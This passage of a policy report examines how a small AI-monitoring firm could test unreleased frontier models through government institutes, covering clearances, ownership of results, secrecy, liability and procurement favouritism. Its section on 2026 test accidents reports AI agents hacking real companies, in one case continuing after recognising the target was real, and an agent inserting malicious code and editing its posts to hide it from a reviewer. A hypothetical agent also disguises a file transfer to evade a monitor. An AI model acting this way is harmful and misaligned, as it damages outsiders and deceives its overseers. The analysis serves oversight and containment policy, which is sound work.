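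The third timeline is optimistic. It assumes that CAISI sponsors the firm as soon as it wins, DCSA accepts the package the first time, and there is no foreign ownership to resolve. It also assumes that the managers who need clearances are also the engineers who will do the testing. If other engineers had to wait until the company was cleared, the firm could lose another six months. But the first few weeks of the managers' clearances may overlap with the 45 days of paperwork.

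Both classified timelines assume that the firm uses someone else's secure premises. Building its own would add 12 to 18 months for accreditation and 64 days for the computer system, extending the third timeline to between 28 and 35 months. Some of that work could run in parallel, but the firm would have to pay for a secure room long before it earned anything from the contract.

None of the three fits within the government's review of a covered frontier model, which lasts up to 30 days. Even the eight-week order would arrive after that review ended, and after a preview as short as GPT-5.6's 12 days.

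The leading model also changes often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the median time between changes at about seven weeks in 2026. At that pace, the lead would change once during the first timeline, about eight times during the second and nearly nine times during the third. A contract that named a particular model would therefore be out of date before the cleared engineers arrived.

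How much this matters depends on the monitor's design. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might need retuning several times during the wait, and the firm would not have access to the unreleased models it needs for that work.

### Would standing arrangements solve the problem?

These timelines start when CAISI chooses the firm, which it could do long before a particular model exists. The firm would sign a contract covering future models and get security clearances for its staff. When a developer supplied a new model, CAISI would place an order and the engineers could begin almost at once.

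The same clearance can cover work on more than one model. A US facility clearance has no expiry date, and continuous checks have largely replaced periodic reinvestigations of cleared people. Staff who already have a clearance can change organisations quickly. According to the Performance Accountability Council, one part of the Defense Department takes up to two days to accept someone whom another part has already vetted. The council does not yet have comparable figures for the rest of the government, so a move to a NIST project might take longer.

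With all of this in place, the firm might need only two weeks to install and check its software on each new model. It could then use the second half of a 30-day review and would have about five weeks before the next leading model appeared. That is a reasonable amount of time to find a fault, repair it and test again. The reply is therefore right about the delay for each model, if the firm has already got through the first year.

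A small firm could still easily lose its readiness. If it had two cleared engineers and one resigned, an uncleared replacement would wait an average of 197 days for clearance. A cleared replacement would cost more and might know nothing about the monitor. A new investor could reopen the foreign-ownership review, because companies must report significant changes within 30 days.

Continuous checks also cause delays. An employee flagged by one can often keep working, but may be unable to move to a new contract until officials resolve the alert. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors told DCSA in September that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. A cleared engineer might therefore be unavailable in the month a new model arrives.

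A standard clearance may also not be enough for the work. US agencies keep some intelligence in restricted compartments, and even a person with Top Secret clearance needs separate approval to access one. If the NSA put part of its cyber benchmark in a compartment, the firm's engineers would have to wait again. Contractors have complained about the approval process for more than a year, although an Air Force pilot program cut processing times by 60 to 80%.

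DCSA's plans to speed up the first step include "rapid, risk-tiered" facility clearances, which could favour a company like the monitoring firm, with simple ownership and no classified material on site. These clearances depend on a new computer system that DCSA is building, and Jones reports that the part for facility clearances is not due until the 2028 fiscal year.

The developer could also still refuse access to a firm with a standing clearance. OpenAI could approve the firm for one model and refuse it for the next, perhaps because the new model had more dangerous abilities or because a rival had invested in the firm. CAISI would need to negotiate advance consent for a series of models, with a short list of reasons for which the developer could object. Without that agreement, the firm could have two cleared engineers ready to start and still spend most of the 30 days waiting for the developer's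 answer.

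## Who owns the results, who keeps them secret, and who is liable?

Suppose the twelve-person firm has an agreement in place, and its monitor is watching an agent that runs on an unreleased model. During one test the agent disguises a forbidden file transfer as a software update, and the monitor misses it. The test has now created five things:

- logs of every step the agent took
- the model's outputs, such as the code it wrote for the transfer
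- a finding about the model, that it can hide transfers inside updates
- an improvement to the tool, once the engineers write a new detection rule
- knowledge in the engineers' heads, because they will remember the trick

The firm wants to sell the improved monitor. The developer does not want its competitors to learn what the model did, while the institute may want to warn other agencies. Standard government terms settle some of these conflicts, but they mainly cover dealings between the government and its supplier or research partner, so the developer would have to protect itself through a separate agreement or added clauses.

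### Ownership under three kinds of agreement

The table shows the usual starting point if the firm runs the test, officials leave the standard terms unchanged and the developer adds none of its own.

| What the test creates | US procurement contract | CRADA | UK government contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | The firm owns what it records. The government can use and publish them, and so can the firm | Usually belong to whoever recorded them. Both sides use them for the research, and NIST can withhold joint results for a time | DSIT owns new rights in them. The firm can use them only for the contract and needs consent to publish |
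| Model outputs | As for logs, though copyright may not exist | As for logs, unless a party has marked them as proprietary | As for logs |
| Findings about the model | Both can use and publish them | Both can use them, and each usually reviews the other's drafts | DSIT owns the report and decides on publication |
| Improvements to the tool | The firm owns them. The government gets a licence, which is very broad for code it paid for | The firm owns what its own staff invent, and the government gets a licence | DSIT owns new code written under the contract, and the firm keeps its older code |
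| Staff knowledge | Nobody owns general skill. Staff can use it but cannot reveal secrets | The same | The same |

The long-standing data clause in US procurement contracts gives the government "unlimited rights" in data that a contractor first produces while doing the work, so the government can publish the data or give it to the firm's competitors. Code that the firm wrote earlier at its own expense gets more protection if the firm marks it properly. The new detection rule could fall into either group, depending on whether the engineers wrote it during the contract or afterwards with the firm's own money. Under a small-business research award, however, the government generally has to keep the firm's data from competitors for 20 years.

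Unlimited rights would also alarm the developer, since the logs describe its model. CAISI would need a special clause specifying which records the firm must treat as the developer's secrets, and would have to give up its right to publish them.

Under a CRADA, ownership of an invention depends on who made it. If the firm's engineers devise a detection rule alone, the firm owns it and the government gets a free licence to use it for government purposes. If a NIST scientist devises it, NIST owns it, but federal law gives the firm the option of an exclusive licence, for reasonable payment, in a field agreed beforehand. The firm should therefore ask for a field as wide as "monitoring AI agents" before the work starts.

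Britain's default contract terms are the riskiest for a company with a product to sell. Under the standard terms for orders like the ones DSIT placed with Faculty in 2024, the buyer owns any new intellectual property, and the supplier can use it only to carry out the contract. A firm that improved its own monitor under these terms could have no right to sell the improved version. DSIT can agree to different terms, such as letting the supplier own the improvements and taking a licence to use them. A grant usually leaves ownership with the recipient, so it would suit product development better.

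The firm would probably keep its detection method as a trade secret, because Britain and the United States both limit patents on software and a detection rule may soon be out of date. If it wants a patent, it has to file before anyone publishes the method, since Britain generally does not allow the year after publication that the United States gives inventors. Under a US government contract, the firm can usually keep the patent if it reports the invention on time and gives the government a licence.

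Copyright does not settle who controls the outputs either. US law requires a human author, so code that a model wrote alone may have no copyright owner. British law favours whoever made the arrangements for creating a computer-generated work, though ministers have considered abolishing this rule. In practice, the developer would control its model's outputs through the access agreement.

### Can the firm use what it learned?

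Developers' ordinary terms may prevent the firm from using the results even where government terms allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their services to build competing products or models. These clauses mainly target companies that copy a model by training another on its answers, but they could also cover a monitor, which is often itself a model trained to sort normal actions from suspicious ones. Published versions of OpenAI's business terms have allowed customers to train such classifiers on its outputs only if they did not sell them to others, and the firm plans to sell its monitor.

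Developers also build their own monitors, so a developer could reasonably call the firm a competitor. The access agreement would have to override the general terms and state that the firm may use the test to improve a named product. The developer could limit this permission to monitoring and still forbid the firm from training a general-purpose model.

The firm's products will reveal some information about the model, whatever the agreement says. A rule that checks software updates for unexpected files reveals almost nothing about the model that inspired it, but a rule tuned to phrases that one model often uses reveals much more, and a competitor that bought the monitor might be able to extract that rule. The developer could ask to review such model-specific rules before the firm ships them.

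Engineers' memories are harder to control. Some technology contracts include a "residuals" clause, which lets people use whatever they remember without notes. A developer would probably refuse one for an unreleased model, but it might let engineers use only general lessons about how agents behave and ban them from revealing the model's design, abilities or release date.

### Keeping the results secret

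US law punishes federal employees who leak company secrets more clearly than contractors who do the same. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Most contractors' staff fall outside that law. Under the Economic Espionage Act, anyone who knowingly steals a trade secret can go to prison for up to ten years, but an engineer who carelessly describes a test at a conference probably hasn't committed that crime. The developer would have to sue for breach of the agreement instead.

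Britain has no general crime of stealing a trade secret. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers government contractors as well as officials, but only for damaging disclosures on certain subjects, such as security and defence. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to pass certain trade secrets to a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. For an ordinary leak to a rival company, the developer would have to bring a civil claim.

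Journalists and competitors can also request documents from the institutes under freedom-of-information laws. The US law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company generally has to show that it keeps the information private, and in some cases that the government promised to keep it private too. The British law exempts information that a department received in confidence if the provider could sue over its release. A separate exemption covers trade secrets and commercial harm, but officials have to weigh it against the public interest. The firm should mark its confidential documents as carefully as the developer does, because a competitor could request its test results.

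Under a CRADA, confidentiality depends on where the information came from. NIST must protect the secrets a partner brings, with no fixed end date. It can also withhold results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have been confidential had a company supplied them. Five years is easily longer than the commercial life of a frontier model, but a containment firm might still be using the same detection method when that period ends.

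The safeguards in Executive Order 14409, which cover matters from confidentiality to insider risk, apply to the government's own access. The Federal Register text neither defines them nor extends them to trusted partners. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) warns that contractors who help the government provide early access could face unusual difficulties over intellectual property and limits on use.

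The firm would also have secrets to protect. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* that officials may ask trusted partners for sensitive information and continuing collaboration. The twelve-person firm's most sensitive information is how its monitor works. Before applying, the firm should know which agencies would receive that information and whether the developer would too.

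Developers usually want to read a report before an outsider publishes it. A review limited to trade secrets is reasonable, because an evaluator may not realise that a harmless-looking figure reveals a model's size. A right to approve the whole text goes further. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. A buyer has less reason to trust a published detection rate if the developer could have blocked an embarrassing one.

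A court can order a firm to hand over its records even if the agreement has a secrecy clause. A developer may also want the firm to delete its logs when a test ends. This is sensible in ordinary cases, but the logs could be evidence after an accident. The agreement should suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects that an agent has reached an outside system.

### The test accidents of 2026

Accidents in 2026 showed how hard it is to divide responsibility between a developer and an outside tester. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, Claude models working with a test environment run by Irregular reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real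 organisations.

The models were trying to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

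Anthropic attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Its prompt had told the models that they had no internet access. The company accepted that checks or live monitoring on either side might have prevented the accidents, and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to run an investigation, but not an admission of legal liability.

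OpenAI (2026) reported a related case on 4 August. It said Irregular had told it on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target, and had then used credentials it found to operate the site. OpenAI described this as separate from the Hugging Face attack. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), a Guardian article carried by The Irish Times, later linked Irregular to the Hugging Face attack too, but OpenAI's first-hand account is better evidence.

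Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. It blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes from CNN. *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (Reuters, 2026) also reports that Meta attributed the internet access to its testing partner's error. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that an unnamed source told The Information the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts.

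Google's case became public only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during an Irregular test. In one case the model guessed a password, and in the other two it used credentials it found in public online repositories. The Irish Times reports that Google saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly because the model had stopped and done no damage, though Google made sure the three companies knew. A spokesperson also said that Google had notified the authorities, according to the Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

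### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the publicly disclosed cases to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario. Its engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional and, through "human oversight", missed a real domain with that name. Internet access was also unintentionally available. Irregular said such accidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it normally had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. It found no evidence of harm to any customer's systems or data.

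This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which says each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The internet connection may have been the shared cause, but a mistaken company name does not explain the booby-trapped package. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that a shared root cause "is not the same thing as a single incident". He also pointed out that the reassurance about customers left out the companies the models had attacked.

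Client confidentiality seems to have shaped what the public learned. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). On 7 August it declined to tell a reporter whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Irregular said it held back its own account until all relevant customers had commented, yet it published that account in August, weeks before Google confirmed anything. A contract or loyalty to a client could likewise keep a containment firm quiet while its reputation suffers.

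Irregular has worked for UK AISI under earlier contracts, but in these cases it was testing for developers. If an institute had brokered the tests, staff at a third organisation could also have misunderstood the setup.

### UK AISI's own accident

Government testers make mistakes too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that UK AISI ran 122 times on seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

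The agent's most serious act was trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. When a human reviewer challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The reviewer refused to approve the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the problem within about an hour.

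No outside firm was involved, and the internet connection was deliberate. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people and services, and some of its prompts wrongly suggested the task had no permitted solution. GitHub confirmed some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. If the twelve-person firm's monitor had been running during this test, an injured company might reasonably have asked why it had not stopped the agents. The firm could have answered that UK AISI chose the network settings, but only if the agreement recorded who controlled them.

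### Who pays under existing law?

Existing law does not clearly settle who is liable. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) describes the developer as the most obvious target for a US civil suit. On 29 September, a public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Lotz, 2026: *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group relies on California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws and says that OpenAI switched off safeguards without supervising the models closely enough. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

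Two larger cases followed in November. Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which seeks court orders rather than damages. California's attorney general then sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, and asked for money. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). All three cases target developers, not testing firms or institutes, and none appears to have produced a ruling on liability yet.

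The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, is poorly suited to these accidents. It allows both prosecutions and civil claims, but Alston & Bird (2026) note that it requires proof of the defendant's state of mind. No court has decided whose intent counts when an AI program breaks in by itself. An appeals court ruled on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the act against Perplexity, whose agents had entered private Amazon accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, though, so the ruling offers little guidance on a model that escapes from a test.

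British criminal law may have a similar gap, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. The law firm notes that Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990, long before autonomous agents existed, and asks whether and when it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of cyber harm.

Breach of contract may be easier to prove. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that an agent's violation of a website's terms could be the most immediate legal basis for a claim, and gives UK AISI's accident on GitHub as an example. Whoever opened the account, or ran the agent that did, might then be liable.

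An injured company could also sue for negligence by showing that someone failed to take reasonable care. Some lawyers and campaigners would prefer strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm its AI agents cause even if it was careful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes this as a core dispute and notes that several companies can share responsibility. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law could cover a firm that fine-tuned a model for a test, and perhaps one that only ran it.

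Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and causes $4 million in financial losses. A court assigns 70% of the blame to the developer, which left a connection open, and 30% to the twelve-person firm, whose monitor was misconfigured. The firm's share is $1.2 million. But California lets a victim collect all of its financial losses from any one of the parties at fault, so the firm could have to pay the full $4 million and then recover $2.8 million from the developer. The victim would probably pursue the developer, which has the money to pay.

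The firm's liability would depend heavily on its role. A company that builds and runs the test environment, as Irregular did, controls the network and can easily be at fault. One that only supplies a monitor, while the institute runs everything else, has promised much less. Its contract should describe the monitor as one safeguard among several and state the monitor's detection rate on public models, so that nobody can later claim the company guaranteed containment.

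Suing an institute is possible but difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence. It does not cover mistakes by independent contractors or decisions that involve policy judgement, and government lawyers might argue that connecting a test to the internet was such a decision. In Britain, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue a government department for negligence much as they could sue a private employer.

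### Indemnities and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The twelve-person firm would want one from CAISI, which requested the test and is backed by the federal government. CAISI generally cannot give one, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. A promise to pay for any damage an escaped agent might cause has no upper limit, so it would normally violate the Act.

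Public Law 85-804 provides a narrow exception for contracts that help national defence and involve unusually hazardous risks, and the Commerce Department is among the agencies that can use it. But officials would have to accept that a software test was hazardous enough, and senior approval could take longer than the test itself. The exception is more realistic for a long programme in a classified laboratory than for a two-week test with a monitor.

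British departments have more freedom. DSIT could offer an indemnity, although Treasury rules require approval and notice to Parliament for large commitments outside its normal business. The standard terms for its 2024 orders instead cap what each side can owe the other, by default at £5 million or 150% of a year's charges, whichever is larger. On a £300,000 contract, the firm could owe DSIT nearly 17 times what it earned. The cap would not apply to a claim from an outside company whose systems the agent had damaged.

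Insurance could cover part of this risk. The firm would need policies for both professional mistakes and cyber incidents, and should check that both pay for damage to outsiders. Many policies exclude deliberate unlawful acts, and an insurer might argue that an agent's intrusion was deliberate. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording for excluding claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. It would be more useful for the firm to describe the actual test to the insurer and get a written answer on whether it is covered than to have a certificate showing a high coverage limit.

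The developer is best placed to promise an indemnity because it knows most about the model and can spread the cost over a large business. It could still refuse, or demand an indemnity from the firm instead. That indemnity would give the developer little protection, because a company with twelve employees could not pay for a serious accident once its insurance ran out.

### Do good faith or government work protect a firm?

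Existing protections for well-meaning researchers mostly don't address the liability that a containment firm faces. In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that developers protect people who test their public models in good faith, because usage policies can forbid the questions a safety test requires. A firm invited to test an unreleased model already has the developer's permission. It needs protection from legal claims by other companies that an agent might attack, and the developer cannot waive those companies' rights.

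Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy does not prevent civil suits or state prosecutions, and researchers are still expected to work in a way designed to avoid harm. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases in which people use AI, including agents, to break into computers. An accidental escape does not fit that instruction well, but a firm would be wise to keep written proof of what it was authorised to test. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has had no general defence for good-faith research, though ministers said in December 2025 that they were considering one.

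A US contractor sometimes shares part of the government's protection from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer of military equipment is not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Older cases protect contractors that carry out the government's lawful instructions.

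The twelve-person firm could use these defences only in limited circumstances. It would have a reasonable argument if CAISI specified the network settings in writing and the firm warned that one connection looked unsafe. A claim over a monitor the firm misconfigured itself would be harder to defend, because CAISI never told it to do that. Courts have disagreed on how far the *Boyle* defence extends beyond military products. A firm working directly for a developer could not rely on either defence, even if CAISI had recommended the firm.

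### Terms that all three parties could accept

A brokered test would need fewer pages than a full research programme, but the standard forms leave too much open. After its partners' accidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification with outside testers. Irregular asked for terms on sharing transcripts that the parties settle before a test. Those requests, together with the ownership problems above, suggest a minimum of eight terms:

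1. **Scope.** The agreement lists the systems that agents may touch, and names the person who controls the internet connection. Someone from each organisation checks the connection before the first run.
2. **Ownership.** The developer owns the model's outputs and the logs of its behaviour. The firm owns its monitor and every improvement to it, and the institute can use the findings for government purposes.
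3. **Use.** The firm may sell a monitor that it improved during the test, despite the developer's usual ban on competing products. It may not train a general-purpose model on the outputs or reveal facts about the unreleased one.
4. **Secrecy.** Each party marks its secrets, and the firm's method gets the same protection as the developer's model. Nothing prevents anyone from reporting a suspected crime to the authorities.
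5. **Publication.** The developer has 30 days to remove trade secrets from a draft. It cannot block overall detection and false-alarm rates merely because they are embarrassing.
6. **Accidents.** Any party can stop the test. They tell one another of a suspected escape within hours, preserve the logs and warn affected outsiders without waiting for a publication review.
7. **Liability.** Each party answers for the parts it controls. The firm's liability to the other two stops at an agreed sum that its insurance covers, and the developer pays outside claims above that sum unless the firm deliberately broke the rules.
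8. **Government limits.** The institute promises no open-ended indemnity, but it records its own instructions and leaves injured outsiders free to bring any claim that the law allows.

The developer would probably object most to the seventh term, because it would take on claims for harm that might be partly the firm's fault, in return for a test it had not asked for. But the lawsuits of 2026 suggest that plaintiffs will sue the developer anyway, and it would gain a written record of who controlled each part of the test. The developer might accept the term more readily for a monitor that only reads records than for one that can halt its agents.

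Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July 2026 and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. By then, one company's stolen credentials had been exposed for an unknown period. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The sixth term, a duty to warn within hours, would have given them up to three more days to change their passwords.

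## Would an institute favour established firms?

An institute that hired, hosted or recommended containment firms would probably favour established ones, even if its officials tried to be fair. Qualifying for government work costs small firms far more relative to their size, and officials have good reasons to choose firms that developers already trust. Political favour could also affect the choice. There is less evidence of this among security vendors, but the US government's treatment of Anthropic shows how much harm it could do.

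### The cost of qualifying

Many costs of government work are the same for every company. A US facility clearance, for example, requires the same three cleared posts whether the company employs twelve people or 12,000. If the paperwork keeps one person busy full-time, that is more than 8% of the twelve-person monitoring firm's staff and less than 0.01% of the larger company's. The wait of more than six months for a Secret clearance also hurts the small firm more, because it has fewer other contracts to cover wages.

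Security approval for cloud services shows how a fixed cost can burden small firms more than large ones. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks cloud services before US agencies use them. The monitoring firm might need FedRAMP approval to sell its monitor to an agency as an online service, though probably not if CAISI installed the software on its own computers. In 2024, GAO reported cost estimates for an authorisation ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. The process has commonly taken a year or more. A $1 million bill would be a third of annual revenue for a firm that earns $3 million, but only 0.03% for a contractor that earns $3 billion.

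FedRAMP has usually required a sponsoring agency too. In 2026 it proposed to reduce its backlog by letting some providers apply without one, according to a law-firm commentary that Mondaq (2026) republished. Providers would qualify only if they had already made substantial progress, got a full assessment by a "trusted assessor" and submitted everything by 16 December. A company just starting out would gain little.

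The British Chambers of Commerce and the data company Tussell estimate that small and medium-sized firms receive around a fifth of Britain's direct public procurement spending, although they account for about half of private-sector turnover. The gap suggests that a firm's size affects its chances of winning government contracts, but part of it exists because governments buy things that small firms can rarely supply, such as warships and motorways. The category also includes companies with up to 249 employees, so the figure is weak evidence of how a firm with twelve would fare.

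UK AISI's record is more encouraging, since Pattern Labs and Gray Swan were young companies when it hired them. Direct awards and lists of approved suppliers also keep the cost of bidding low. However, a small firm can get a direct award only if officials already know about the firm.

### How one contract leads to the next

An official who has never seen a monitor in use will ask who else has used it, and few experienced firms are available to choose from. The Council on Foreign Relations expects that, after access itself, the scarcest resource will be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. It notes that this expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector.

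Pattern Labs, Faculty and Scale AI could each point to an earlier government contract when an institute took them on for later work.

Developers also choose familiar firms. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI cited its "years of work with third party evaluators" when it announced the agreements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack, and both METR and Apollo were early members of the US consortium. These firms may be the best candidates, but an equally good newcomer would have had fewer chances to prove itself.

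A scoring rule can turn this advantage into a barrier. Suppose CAISI marks bids out of 100 and reserves 30 points for experience with frontier models. An established firm scores 25 of those 30 and 50 of the remaining 70, for a total of 75. The twelve-person firm has no such experience, so it would lose even with all 70 of the other points. It could get that experience only by working on a frontier model, which is what it is bidding to do.

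Close ties to one developer can also hurt a firm, as Scale found after Meta bought almost half of it. Reputation therefore favours firms that several developers trust and none owns. This standard is reasonable, but very few firms meet it.

### Political favour

Executive Order 14409 lets officials help select trusted partners without published criteria. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* pointed out that this effectively gives the administration a role in deciding which companies join programmes like Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order an imperfect "step in the right direction" but warned that an administration could weaponise the choice of partners. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs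 Guardrails*, one of the center's scholars praised the order but feared that the review could become gatekeeping that favours incumbents.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the government and a developer might never release a covered model to the public, which would leave trusted partners with privileged access indefinitely. A monitoring vendor among those partners could then keep improving its product on a model its competitors could not use.

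The White House may also want more control than the order gives it. In July, CNBC reported that the GOLD EAGLE programme would let the White House approve which companies can use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (as reported in Quartz, 2026). CNBC cited one unnamed source, and the White House had publicly described the programme as a way to coordinate work on software flaws. The report is weak evidence, though it is consistent with the administration's involvement in limiting the GPT-5.6 preview.

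The best-documented dispute involves a developer, Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government stop its contractors from using a company's products. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that he announced the decision four days before issuing the formal determination on 3 March 2026.

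The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in California rejected one designation, finding that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law focused "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

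On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample, though, and appeals courts grant few such requests. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

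For now, the Defense Department can stop its contractors from using Anthropic products on its projects, but the ruling does not bar those products from the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors and subcontractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption. The twelve-person firm could be one of them if its monitor used Claude to judge whether an agent's actions were suspicious. It might then have to replace Claude and retest the product before working for the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

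The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to containment products. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. A monitoring vendor can also update its software, which is designed to stop AI systems from doing certain things. If the software blocked an action that a military commander considered lawful and necessary, the department could make a similar argument against the vendor, though no court has considered such a case.

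Collin Burns may also have lost his job as CAISI director because of his links to Anthropic. He left less than a week after he took office in April. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says that reports at the time suggested the administration had forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without a public explanation. If the reports about Burns are right, hiring experienced engineers from a developer could count against a containment firm.

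There is no public case of officials rejecting a containment firm because of its politics or connections, though such a case would be hard to detect if selection were secret.

### The case for a short list

A short list of known firms could still be good policy. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that giving the whole government access to unreleased models would needlessly slow procurement and expose the models to theft. The foundation would limit access to vetted teams in agencies with security missions and, in some cases, private operators of critical infrastructure. The same argument applies to containment firms. If each firm independently had a 2% chance of leaking something during a test, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five firms and 64% with 50.

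This is a good argument for admitting few firms, but not necessarily for admitting the same ones each time. An institute could fill one of five places with a newcomer that met the security requirements. The total risk would rise only if the newcomer was more likely to leak than the firm it replaced. A small firm's network may well be weaker, but the institute could reduce that difference by making every firm work on the institute's computers.

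Experience is also useful evidence, because a firm that has already contained a misbehaving agent knows about faults that a newcomer might overlook. But Irregular had worked for several leading developers when its tests gave their models access to the internet. When developers rely on the same supplier, one mistake can also affect several of them at once.

An institute could avoid choosing between private assessors by doing the work itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry. This makes sense for testing models, but vendors would still need model access to develop monitors unless the government wrote all its containment software itself.

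The alternative to an institute's list may be a developer's list, which can be even less open. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the access given to OpenAI's four new assessors is very narrow. She says only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can use OpenAI's internal messaging system. One of the assessors, Apollo, said it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

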